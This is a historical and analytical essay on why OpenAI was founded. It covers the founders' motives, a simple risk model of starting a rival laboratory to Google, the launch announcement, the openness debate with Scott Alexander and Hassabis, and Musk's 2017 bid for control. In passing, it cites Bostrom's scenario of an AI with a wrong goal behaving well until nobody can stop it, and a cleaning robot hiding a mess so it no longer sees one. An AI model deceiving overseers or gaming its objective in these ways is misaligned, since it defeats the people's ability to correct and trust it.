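One could reasonably object to relying on grants because academics might lack access to the most advanced systems and companies might ignore their findings. Someone worried about concentration of power would have a more basic objection, because solving the control problem makes an AI do what its developer intends, which would make Google's AI more obedient to Google. The founders' preference for a laboratory over grants is therefore much easier to understand if they feared Google's power and not only loss of control.

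Musk had already tried to **influence DeepMind from inside**, first as an investor and then as a member of its oversight board. But he had probably agreed to Altman's plan before that board met. Researchers could also have argued for caution from inside Google, where Sutskever already worked. Recruiting careful people away from Google might even make Google less careful, and their new employer could easily overlook that effect.

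A joint project with DeepMind would have been closest to Bostrom's advice, and Hassabis hoped for a single team. Musk's distrust of Hassabis and Page probably ruled it out. Brockman still hoped for something more cooperative than a contest. In November he wrote to Musk that he wanted the laboratory to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the conversation towards "humanity winning". He added that this was also the best way to establish the laboratory as a leading research institution.

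According to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*, Musk testified that he had wanted a new laboratory to counterbalance Google and keep AGI free from pressure to make a profit. Freedom from that pressure is at least a reason why a new laboratory might be safer than Google. Brockman wrote about the same advantage years before the trial, so it isn't only a legal argument. However, Musk had suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit in November 2015, and he acknowledged in court that his own AI company is run for profit.

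### A simple model of the decision

A little arithmetic makes it easier to see what the founders had to believe. The numbers below are only an illustration, and nobody in 2015 is known to have used them. A "catastrophe" here can be either loss of control or a permanent seizure of power. The model has five quantities:

- *a* is the chance of catastrophe if Google leads alone.
- *b* is the chance of catastrophe if the new laboratory leads.
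- *q* is the chance that the new laboratory gets there first.
- *c* is the danger removed by having a counterweight at all, even one that never wins.
- *r* is the race effect, the danger added because both laboratories hurry.

Without a new laboratory, the danger is *a*. With one, there is a chance *q* that the danger is *b* instead, which lowers the average danger by *q*(*a* − *b*). The counterweight then removes *c* and the race adds *r*. Starting the laboratory therefore makes the world safer only if

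*q*(*a* − *b*) + *c* > *r*.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if Google wins the race and 10 per cent if the new laboratory wins. If the new laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of winning and has no effect as a counterweight, it lowers the overall risk by one percentage point, from 20 per cent to 19. If its entry also intensified the race enough to add more than one point, the overall risk would rise, even though the new laboratory is half as likely as Google to cause a catastrophe if it wins.

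The table shows how large the race effect could be, in percentage points, before the new laboratory did more harm than good. It keeps Google's danger at 20 per cent and the new laboratory's at 10.

| Chance that the new laboratory wins | No counterweight benefit | Benefit of 2 points | Benefit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The new laboratory's carefulness hardly matters if it is unlikely to win. Even a perfectly safe laboratory with a 10 per cent chance of winning would lower the danger by only two points. A founder who thought Google was almost impossible to catch, as Altman says he did, therefore needed a large counterweight benefit to justify starting. That benefit, *c*, depends on the speed of the takeoff. In a slow takeoff, a strong second laboratory could offer people an alternative to Google for years. In a fast one,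 it would probably be irrelevant by the time people needed an alternative, and *c* would be close to zero.

Two people could agree about how dangerous Google was and still disagree about whether the project was worthwhile. An optimistic founder might choose the bottom right of the table and conclude that it was worthwhile unless the race added more than ten points of danger. A critic who expected a fast takeoff might choose the top left, where half a point of added danger is enough to make the project harmful.

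In practice the quantities also depend on one another. A weak laboratory does little to balance Google, but it also does little to intensify the race. As it gets stronger, it becomes more likely to win and better at balancing Google, but the race also gets closer, and in Bostrom's model teams that are nearly tied cut the most precautions. So the founders could not assume a 50 per cent chance of winning and also assume that their laboratory would affect the race as little as a weak one.

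Hiring from Google complicates the calculation further. In the first example, suppose that losing some careful researchers raised Google's danger from 20 to 21 per cent. Google still wins nine times out of ten, so the overall danger rises by 0.9 percentage points, which cancels nearly all the benefit of the new laboratory.

The founders could reply that Google already had competitors. Facebook and Baidu were hiring, and Nadella testified that Microsoft was waiting to see how it could take part. If a race was already under way, one more laboratory might not make it much worse. But those companies could also act as counterweights to Google, so adding another would do less good too. Facebook and Baidu might not have been the counterweights the founders wanted, but the founders would then have needed to make an argument about whom to trust.

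They also had a more hopeful reply, that a careful newcomer could make other laboratories more careful. This could happen if laboratories competed to be seen as the most responsible, as Mallaby's "competitive safety thing" suggests. Competition would then reduce the danger, so starting the laboratory would help even if it never won. This would work only if customers, researchers or governments could recognise caution and rewarded it.

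The size of the danger was not enough to justify building AGI. If the control problem is so hard that Google and the new laboratory would each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, it makes no difference to safety which of them wins, and only the benefit of having a counterweight to Google could justify a second laboratory. Bostrom's argument about loss of control applied to every developer. It gave the founders a reason to think that *a*, the risk from Google, was high, but to justify building AGI themselves, they also had to believe that *b*, the risk from their own laboratory, was lower.

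## What did OpenAI promise at its launch, and did openness answer the warnings?

Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, at the end of a week-long AI conference in Montreal. They promised a non-profit that would try to benefit humanity as a whole and spread AI widely. It would encourage its researchers to publish, and it would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, they wrote, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. In private, Altman had already planned an exception to this openness, and within a month Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

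### What the announcement covered

*OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), written for the Future of Life Institute, which had held the Puerto Rico meeting in January, reproduces the full text of the launch announcement from the day it was published. Without its headings and byline, the text has 31 sentences. The table sorts them by main subject, though a few would fit in more than one row.

| Main subject | Sentences | Examples |
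|---|---|---|
| AI research, past and future | 11 | The history of chess programs, the success of deep learning |
| Who should have AI or benefit from it | 6 | Humanity as a whole, everyone rather than shareholders |
| Staff and recruits | 6 | The names of researchers and advisers, an appeal to "the best in the field" |
| Publishing and collaboration | 2 | Papers, code and shared patents |
| Danger | 1 | Damage to society from AI "built or used incorrectly" |
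| Organisation, donors and contact details | 5 | The co-chairs, the $1 billion |

OpenAI's launch announcement discusses danger in one sentence, and the first half of that sentence is about how much human-level AI could benefit society. The second half is about AI being "built incorrectly", which could mean loss of control, or "used incorrectly", which is a problem with its users. The only other reference to safety is the word "safely" in a sentence about distributing AI.

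Brockman and Sutskever did not mention extinction, and they wrote only of AI reaching human performance, never of superintelligence. Altman expected more than that. The journalist Steven Levy asked him whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence, and Altman said he expected it would, according to the interview as quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) in *Should AI Be Open?*

Concentration of power gets more space, but only one of the six sentences in its row of the table is directly about it. In that sentence, the founders hope that AI will be an extension of individual human wills and broadly distributed. The other five are mostly about not having to make a profit, and a laboratory that gives up profit can still have enormous power over everyone else.

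Six sentences of the text are about staff and recruits. The two about publishing could also count, because researchers' careers depend on their papers. The long passage on deep learning would also have interested specialists more than the public. By this count, at least a quarter of the text was for or about researchers, which fits Musk's remark that the whole point was to attract talent. Many leading researchers thought the alarm about superintelligence was premature, so a warning about extinction could have put off the people the founders wanted to hire.

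Journalists disagreed about what OpenAI was for. Higginbotham (2015), writing for Fortune on the day of the launch, quoted the announcement's opening lines about benefiting humanity without needing to make a profit. The Next Web instead gave the announcement's sentence about AI's potential benefit and damage as the reason OpenAI existed. The subtitle of The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) referred to preventing "an AI superpower takeover".

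Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, connected OpenAI with Bostrom, a link the founders had left out, although he was not very worried himself. He also repeated Higginbotham's complaint that the project had plenty of technology celebrities but no policymakers or consumer advocates. The complaint was fair, since OpenAI meant to act for all of humanity.

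### How Musk and Altman drafted the opening

Brockman sent Musk an early draft on 22 November. His priority was to appeal to the researchers they wanted to hire. Musk replied that he wanted the message to appeal more to the general public, because it would be valuable to have people "root for us to succeed". He suggested a longer version with more technical detail for recruits.

By 8 December Musk had changed his emphasis. He told Altman that the announcement was all about talent and that he was "not sure Greg totally gets that". This was unfair to Greg Brockman, who had said much the same to Musk two weeks earlier.

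In the same email Musk proposed an opening in which OpenAI would spread AI technology as broadly as possible, so that the technology's power would not be "overly concentrated" and AI would develop towards the future that humanity as a whole wanted. Altman replied an hour later with a shorter version, writing that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few", and neither man mentioned safety.

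In the published version, AI was to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Between 8 and 11 December, somebody removed the explicit reference to concentrated power and added a condition about safety. That condition allowed OpenAI to hold something back, whereas Musk's wording had set no limit on how far it should spread AI.

The copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website omits this condition and ends the sentence at "as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). Alexander quoted the shorter wording on 17 December, so the change probably came within six days of the launch. It is not clear who made it or why. An editor may only have wanted to fix a clumsy phrase, but the edit removed the announcement's only explicit limit on openness.

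The drafts are useful evidence because Musk and Altman each had about a hundred words to explain what mattered about OpenAI. Both wrote about who would have the technology. They were writing for recruits, who may have found a warning about concentrated power easier to accept than one about extinction. Even so, Musk left loss of control out of his draft after spending most of 2014 warning the public about it.

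### The bylaw nobody announced

Altman had described a more specific safety plan to Musk on 20 November, in an email that OpenAI later published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

Musk criticised the proposed structure in his reply but did not mention the bylaw. In June Altman had also expected the founders to keep discussing which work to open-source (publish as code that anyone may use and change) and which to keep private. The private plan was therefore never unlimited openness. OpenAI told the public that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish, but did not say that the board might stop them.

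The omission does not look like an attempt to deceive recruits, because Altman wanted the rule mentioned in their contracts. But it gave everyone else a simpler picture of OpenAI than the founders had.

The rule also only partly answered the warnings, because it covered the release of dangerous technology but not its development. Controlling releases could help prevent people outside the laboratory from misusing a discovery. But Bostrom argued that an AI with the wrong goal could be dangerous before anyone decided to publish it, and that it might behave well until nobody could stop it. A board that voted only on releases might never vote on such a system.

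The bylaw would also have let the five members of the planned board decide which discoveries were too dangerous for everyone else to have. A laboratory that takes safety seriously may not be able to avoid some such arrangement, but it is hard to reconcile with the hope expressed in the announcement that AI would be evenly distributed.

### The billion dollars

Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that amount would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and on 22 November he proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment. He told Brockman he would cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

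The announcement named nine funders, including Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, and credited them jointly with the $1 billion. Readers could not have known that, at least in November, the total had depended on Musk's promise to cover whatever the others did not provide.

The non-profit received far less than that. In March 2024, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI published figures that put his gifts at under $45 million and everyone else's at over $90 million. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported the same amounts in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*. The total, roughly $135 million, is closer to the sum that Brockman and Altman first had in mind than to the one Musk wanted to announce.

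This doesn't prove that the pledge was false when the founders made it. Musk could afford to keep his promise, and OpenAI warned in the announcement that it would spend little of the money at first. But Musk chose the amount for how it would sound next to two competitors. He may have done so to beat them, or because good researchers would not join a laboratory that looked certain to fail.

### Why the researchers came

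OpenAI had nine founding staff apart from its co-chairs. Several could have earned far more elsewhere, and their employers and other companies tried to keep them from joining. *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*, a 2016 article in Wired, reports that last-minute offers forced Musk and Altman to delay the announcement. Wojciech Zaremba, who had interned at Google and Facebook, called the sums "borderline crazy".

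On the morning of the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers the next day. He said DeepMind was cornering people at the conference, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Altman's account of his competitor's plan was second-hand, so DeepMind may not have intended to go that far, but the Wired article confirms that companies made large offers.

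Brockman described the founding team's pay in an email to Musk on 21 February 2016. The team had accepted offers of $175,000 a year each. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore counteroffers in return. Each also received Y Combinator stock, which Brockman put at 0.25 per cent. He valued 0.12 per cent at $125,000 and thought it might be worth about $750,000 in eight years, when the holders could sell it. On the same assumptions, 0.25 per cent was worth about $260,000 at the time and might have reached about $1.6 million.

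Some researchers gave up much more money than others by joining OpenAI. According to the email, Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. John Schulman's offer from DeepMind was $250,000 in total, and he thought he could easily negotiate $300,000. After the raise, OpenAI's package was probably better than DeepMind's for Schulman, but Zaremba still appears to have given up a lot of money.

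The later candidates in Brockman's email also had mixed feelings about money. Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock, worried about taking such a large pay cut. Ian Goodfellow was earning about $765,000 a year at Google. He said money was not his main concern, but he wanted to be sure he could buy a house near San Francisco. Musk responded by offering more money.

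Researchers who take a pay cut must value something else about the job, but we can't infer what from the pay cut alone. Altman believed the whole team was "motivated by the mission", and he said people joked that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That mission could mean safer AI, open science or keeping AI away from Google. Joining a small group of very good colleagues is attractive in itself.

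Brockman gave the fullest account of his reasons in *My path to OpenAI*, where he wrote that "moving humanity to safe human-level AI" was the one problem he could imagine happily working on for the rest of his life. He was interested in AI before the warnings of 2014. During a gap year after high school, he read Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence and tried to write a chatbot.

He came back to AI in 2015 partly because deep learning now worked. He convinced a sceptical friend of this by showing him a phone that could translate printed text through its camera without an internet connection. He also kept meeting very capable people in the field, which he called "a strong signal". Safety is part of his stated goal, but he spends much more of the post on his excitement about building AI and his admiration for the people doing it. He doesn't mention Bostrom or any wish to stop Google.

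Sutskever was the most important recruit. Brockman recalled in a later post that the founders still lacked "an AI technical visionary" when he and Altman began assembling a team. Fortune (2025) reports that Musk recruited Sutskever personally. On launch day Musk asked Altman whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. The announcement, which named Sutskever as research director, was due out little more than an hour later.

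Sutskever hesitated for a long time, probably because he had strong reasons on both sides. Google had offered him a great deal of money, judging by Brockman's remark in February about the numbers it "threw at Ilya". Sutskever also clearly understood the concern about loss of control when he wrote about it in January. But neither fact establishes why he chose OpenAI, and Musk's personal attention may have mattered as much as any argument.

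Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano had attended the dinner where the founders discussed the plan, but none of them was on the launch team. Amodei and Christiano knew the arguments about loss of control particularly well. The announcement introduced a group of engineers and machine learning researchers, and it gave nobody special responsibility for safety.

One of the New Yorker reporters interviewed in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* thinks that talk of terrible danger was, surprisingly, a good way to recruit people. It makes a job sound important, and a researcher who fears AI may want to be close enough to influence it. The announcement contains very little of this pitch, so if the founders used it in 2015, they must have done so mainly in conversation. Brockman's phrase "safe human-level AI" suggests that the warnings had some effect on him. For most of the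 others, the surviving emails are better evidence of their pay at OpenAI than of their fears.

### Could many AIs restrain a bad one?

Musk and Altman explained their remedy more fully to Levy. Musk said that one school of thought favoured many AIs and another a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman said everything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help somebody like Dr Evil, the villain of the Austin Powers films. Musk called it an excellent question that the founders had debated "quite a bit".

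Altman answered that most humans are good and can together contain the bad ones, and he thought it likely that many AIs would stop an occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else would be much worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went "off the rails" or if Dr Evil controlled it.

His answer covers both dangers in Bostrom's book, loss of control (an AI going off the rails) and concentration of power (Dr Evil owning the only powerful AI). But the comparison assumes that most of the AIs will be good. We have long experience to support that assumption about humans, but those who issued the warnings disputed it for superintelligences, since Bostrom had argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.

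Having many AIs also helps less if they share the same faults. Suppose each design has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that makes an AI hostile. If a thousand AIs had completely different designs, about a hundred would be hostile and the other nine hundred might contain them. If all thousand used the same published design, there would be a 10 per cent chance that every one of them was hostile. Real cases would fall in between, but giving everyone the same code makes shared flaws more likely.

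Altman's remedy is more promising against human misuse, although even there a majority of good people may not be enough. Many computer attacks fail because defenders use the same tools to find weaknesses first. But an engineered virus, which Altman had discussed in his blog post as a threat to humanity, might spread faster than defenders could develop a vaccine, even if they had equally powerful AIs.

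### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, who had no laboratory to protect, opened his reply on 17 December with a fable. In it, worried elites in the 1920s try to prevent any nation from monopolising the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but it will destroy half the world if the builder makes a mistake. They send instructions to every household, and somebody makes the mistake within a week.

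Alexander thought that Altman and Musk had misunderstood the danger by asking who would "use" a superintelligence. He wrote that if even Dr Evil could reliably control the first one, people should celebrate, because someone would have solved the control problem. He also imagined a Dr Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe, and a Dr Amoral, who does not care about safety and wants to finish first.

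Dr Amoral has the advantage because he skips the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr Good, giving her enough of a lead to be careful. If she publishes her discoveries, she loses that lead, because Dr Amoral can download them and switch on a superintelligence while she is still testing. The least careful person in the world then sets the pace. This is Bostrom's race, except that the leader helps the others catch up.

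The argument is strongest if takeoff is fast. Alexander's example is an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and has started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. He thought this possible because it took about twenty million years to get from cow-like intelligence to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach nuclear weapons. If takeoff were that fast, people would have almost no time to own and use competing AIs, so it would hardly matter how widely OpenAI had distributed them.

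The value of openness therefore depends on both the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of control.

| | AI is easy to control | AI is hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | Many people have useful AIs, which limits the power of any one owner | Flawed AIs spread widely, but people may have time to find and fix the flaws |
| Fast takeoff | The first person to finish may gain power over everyone, and openness helps malicious people too | The least careful developer can start something nobody can stop |

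Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if takeoff is slow and control is easy. He thought it was harmful if takeoff is fast, whether control is easy or hard. He said the least about a slow takeoff in which control is hard. The effect of openness is uncertain in that case, because it would give more people access to dangerous systems but would also let independent researchers examine them.

He was more certain at first. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute printed that day, he wrote that he thought we live in a world where AI progresses very quickly and is very hard to control. In the version of *Should AI Be Open?* now on his blog, he only asks what would happen if that were true. The change makes his argument easier to defend, and it also lets someone who expects a slow takeoff accept most of his reasoning and still support OpenAI.

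Alexander was least convincing on concentration of power. He argued that a government would break up or regulate any company that gradually gained too much power, so a company could escape control only through a sudden advance. But a company could also gain power slowly by making itself indispensable to the government. A government could also use AI to oppress its own citizens, which worried Geoffrey Hinton.

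Alexander also argued that a world run by Larry Page would be far better than human extinction. That is true, but a sensible decision also depends on how likely each outcome is. Someone who thought a permanent tyranny much more likely than extinction could reasonably accept a small extra risk of extinction to prevent the tyranny. Alexander complained that the founders had not made that case, and they did not make it in the interview with Levy.

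### Hassabis's email and Sutskever's answer

Demis Hassabis sent Musk the essay on 2 January 2016. Earlier copies of his email had the sender's name blacked out, but a trial document in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem. He thought the founders' approach was very dangerous and might increase the risk to the world, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

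Hassabis had a competitor's reasons to object to openness. Musk had listened to DeepMind's plans before helping to start OpenAI, and OpenAI's openness was attracting researchers DeepMind wanted. Hassabis also hoped that one careful team would build AGI, and publishing everything would make that goal much harder to reach. But Alexander, who had no competing company, had made the same argument, so Hassabis's interests are not enough reason to dismiss it.

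Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman a few minutes later. Sutskever answered within the hour and did not dispute the objection, which he summarised accurately. If takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he wrote, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware to build unsafe AI.

His solution was for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the word "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the short and perhaps medium term, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

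Sutskever's position was more sensible than Altman's public one. The image classifiers and speech recognition systems of 2015 were not going to destroy the world, so publishing research on them carried little danger. A laboratory could publish while its work was harmless and stop when the work became dangerous. Until then, openness would attract people who cared about open science, and other researchers could check and use the results.

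The plan would require a laboratory to recognise the dangerous stage before it had published anything that mattered, and in a fast takeoff it might get very little warning. A general principle published years earlier could also turn out to be the important one, and the laboratory could not take it back.

Sutskever's plan would also undermine the remedy Altman had described to Levy, in which many AIs in many hands would keep one another in check. OpenAI would stop sharing its methods just as they became powerful enough for sharing to matter. Everyone was still supposed to share the benefits, but a few people at OpenAI would control the technology and decide what counted as a fair share. They might well be more trustworthy than Google's managers, but their power would be just as concentrated.

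Sutskever was answering a direct challenge about safety, yet the only benefit he claimed for publishing research was that it helped OpenAI to hire. He did not mention Altman's argument that openness protects people from a single dominant AI, though he was writing a quick reply to colleagues and may have believed that argument too.

The founders' public explanation moved closer to this position in March, when a fact-checker from Wired sent Brockman some questions. Brockman proposed to answer that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term but might later delay sharing a potentially dangerous technology. He still said the most promising approach was to make AI an extension of individual human wills, since agents of similar ability could restrain a bad one, but added that he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers". Musk approved the reply, which described the plan more honestly than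 the launch announcement had but came three months after the founding team had joined.

### Which danger did openness address?

Openness was mainly a response to concentration of power. It does nothing to make a single AI's goals safer, although it can help researchers find and fix flaws if progress is slow enough. Under the assumptions that most alarmed Bostrom, openness would help careless developers catch up with careful ones.

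Bostrom's 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treated openness about source code and science separately from openness about safety methods and goals. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good. He expected most forms of openness to be beneficial in the short term, but thought that sharing code and science could later make the AI race so close that no team could win while using safety measures that slowed it down. His view was similar to Sutskever's, that OpenAI should share less as AI became more powerful. OpenAI did not distinguish between kinds of openness in its launch announcement, which promised to share papers, code and patents but did not mention safety methods.

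Openness was a weaker remedy than Musk and Altman suggested, even against concentration of power. Google could read OpenAI's papers too, and it had more computers and researchers to make use of them. It did not have to publish anything in return, since Altman told Levy that people who adapted OpenAI's work would not have to share the result. Free research would help small companies and universities, but it might help the best-equipped laboratory most.

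Openness could limit Google's power only if talent and ideas mattered more than hardware, because many groups could then use shared ideas to build comparable systems. It was reasonable to believe this in 2015. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that AI was out of reach because key ideas were missing, that such ideas came from top people, and that large computer clusters were useful but less important. By mid-2017 he was telling Musk that OpenAI needed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". If OpenAI believed this, it could no longer expect free papers and code to limit Google's power.

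## What does the founders' conduct after 2015 show about their motives?

From 2016 on, Musk pressed OpenAI to catch up with DeepMind, and in 2017 he asked to control the company that would try. Brockman and Sutskever refused, partly because they feared he could become a dictator, though they were also thinking about money. The founders kept writing about safety, but none of the quarrels in their published emails was about whether to slow down.

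All three motives led the founders to do the same things as long as the aims behind them agreed. We learn more about the motives from what the founders did when they had to give something up.

| Motive | What a founder with this motive should accept | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of loss of control | Spending on safety, delay, cooperation with competitors | Hurrying whatever the risk |
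| Fear of concentrated power | Limits on everyone's power, including his own | Asking for sole control |
| Rivalry | Almost any cost of overtaking one competitor | Being content for another careful laboratory to win |

The founders' conduct in 2017 or 2023 is weaker evidence of their motives at the founding than their emails from 2015. By 2017 they knew that AGI might cost billions of dollars, and they had an organisation worth fighting over. A person can start a laboratory to protect the world from Google and only later come to enjoy running it. Later conduct is most useful as evidence where it continues something already visible in 2015.

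### Musk's fear of DeepMind

On 22 February 2016, seven weeks after Hassabis warned him about open-sourcing AI, Musk told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people. Otherwise, he wrote, "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind win would be really bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Three days earlier, he had written that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" within two or three years was probably more than 10 per cent.

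Musk's stated reason was about power, although "whipped" suggests a contest. Anyone who sincerely believed a competitor had a one-in-ten chance of soon ruling the world would be under stress, whether or not he disliked its leader. But Musk did not mention any precaution that DeepMind had neglected or that OpenAI should take.

Musk's fear of AI and his preoccupation with DeepMind both predate OpenAI's launch. In November 2015 he suggested calling the laboratory "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of the trial exhibits. In the same exchange he wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief".

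In December 2016, Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, because "Sense of urgency is not as high". Someone worried mainly about losing control of AI might have welcomed less urgency.

Musk can reasonably defend his urgency as necessary to counterbalance Google, which could simply ignore a slow laboratory that never built anything important. Someone who feared Google's power would want OpenAI to hurry, just as someone who wanted to beat Google would, so we can't infer Musk's motive from his urgency. Better evidence is how he treated limits on his own power and other laboratories that might also have counterbalanced Google.

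### How much of the work was about safety?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, turned some of the worries about badly specified goals into problems that people could study on existing systems. In its main example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one. Three of the six authors, Amodei, Olah and Christiano, had been at the Rosewood dinner. But Amodei and Olah were working at Google at the time, and only one author, John Schulman, worked at OpenAI. The paper is therefore equally good evidence that staff at OpenAI and at Google took the control problem seriously.

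A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to teach software a goal that is hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of the software's behaviour and chose the better one, and the software inferred the goal from their choices. This kind of cooperation would be expected from founders who feared losing control of AI, but not from founders motivated by rivalry, although a joint paper required little sacrifice from either laboratory.

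The founders' emails suggest that safety was a small part of their discussions with Musk. Sutskever's update of June 2017, which OpenAI published, has sections on computing power, the video game Dota 2, learning new games, robotics and self-play, in which software improves by competing against copies of itself. It has no section on safety. In July he listed four things OpenAI needed in order to be "in the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, more staff and a large hardware advantage. The closest he came to safety was a report on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. He was far too optimistic about that problem, which he expected to solve completely by the end of August.

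These emails are better evidence of what Sutskever thought would interest Musk than of how much time the staff spent on safety. He was asking a donor for hardware, and OpenAI has blacked out parts of what he wrote.

Brockman gave safety more weight in January 2018, when he told Musk that OpenAI should put increasing effort into the control problem. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI should make clear that it would not risk destroying the world in a close race. No other founder in these emails put preventing loss of control so plainly ahead of winning.

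However, he wrote this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. In the same email he proposed a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020. He also believed that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. If he was right, hurrying would add little risk. With that belief, he didn't have to choose between safety and speed, so we can't tell from this email which he would have chosen.

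OpenAI came closest to making a real sacrifice in its charter of April 2018, where it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It added in March 2019, when it announced its for-profit arm, that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors then got little or nothing. The charter addressed the race effect, which Altman had left out of his posts and emails in 2015. But OpenAI would decide for itself who shared its values. Its leaders had recently agreed that Hassabis might create a dictatorship, so they would probably have ruled out DeepMind, the laboratory they were most likely to be racing.

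### Musk asks for control

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought that donations would not pay for the computers they needed, and Musk agreed that a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. He also worried about China, which he thought would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied with a three-stage plan in which OpenAI would remain a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit in 2018, and turn into a "government project" at an unknown date. The last stage is the closest the founders came to the joint state project that Bostrom had discussed, but nothing in the later emails suggests that they pursued it.

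On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step, and six weeks of negotiation followed. Altman discussed giving the four main founders equal shares. Musk refused. Lopatto and Lawler reported Brockman's testimony that Musk told them he could start another AI company tomorrow: "One tweet is all it takes".

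Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares, initial control of the company and the role of chief executive. OpenAI's leaders recall him giving two reasons: he had suffered before from not having control, and he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Neither reason relates to Google or the dangers of AI.

His terms were less extreme than "absolute control" suggests, and he had supplied most of the money. On 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board of 12, or 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world", and he would appoint four of the 16. If everyone else on the board was truly against him and the other founders, he thought, "we should probably lose". Someone who cared only about power probably would not have offered these limits.

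But he seems to have wanted the others to trust him to carry them out. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract promising to give up control, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman recalled that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children. OpenAI had given much the same account before the trial, but both accounts come from Musk's opponents in the lawsuit.

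### Brockman and Sutskever refuse

On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could design one that prevented this. They doubted his promise to step back because he had insisted on being chief executive while saying that he hated the job.

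Brockman and Sutskever's refusal of Musk's terms is the best evidence in the emails that any of the founders sincerely feared concentration of power. They objected to it even on their own side, although they told Musk that joining forces with him would give them their greatest chance of success. If they had mainly wanted to beat DeepMind, they should have accepted his terms. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. He had already been withholding his usual quarterly donation of $5 million since August.

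Still, they had nearly signed, and they admitted in the same email that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions. They said they had not pushed on control because their shares seemed good enough. They wrote that Altman had stood his ground while they were ready to sweep the long-term question "under the rug".

They had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since the reasons he gave had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. In his published reply the next morning, Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. They had worked closely with him for almost two years and could not tell what he wanted, so we should be cautious about inferring his motives from his emails.

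### Money and the private notes

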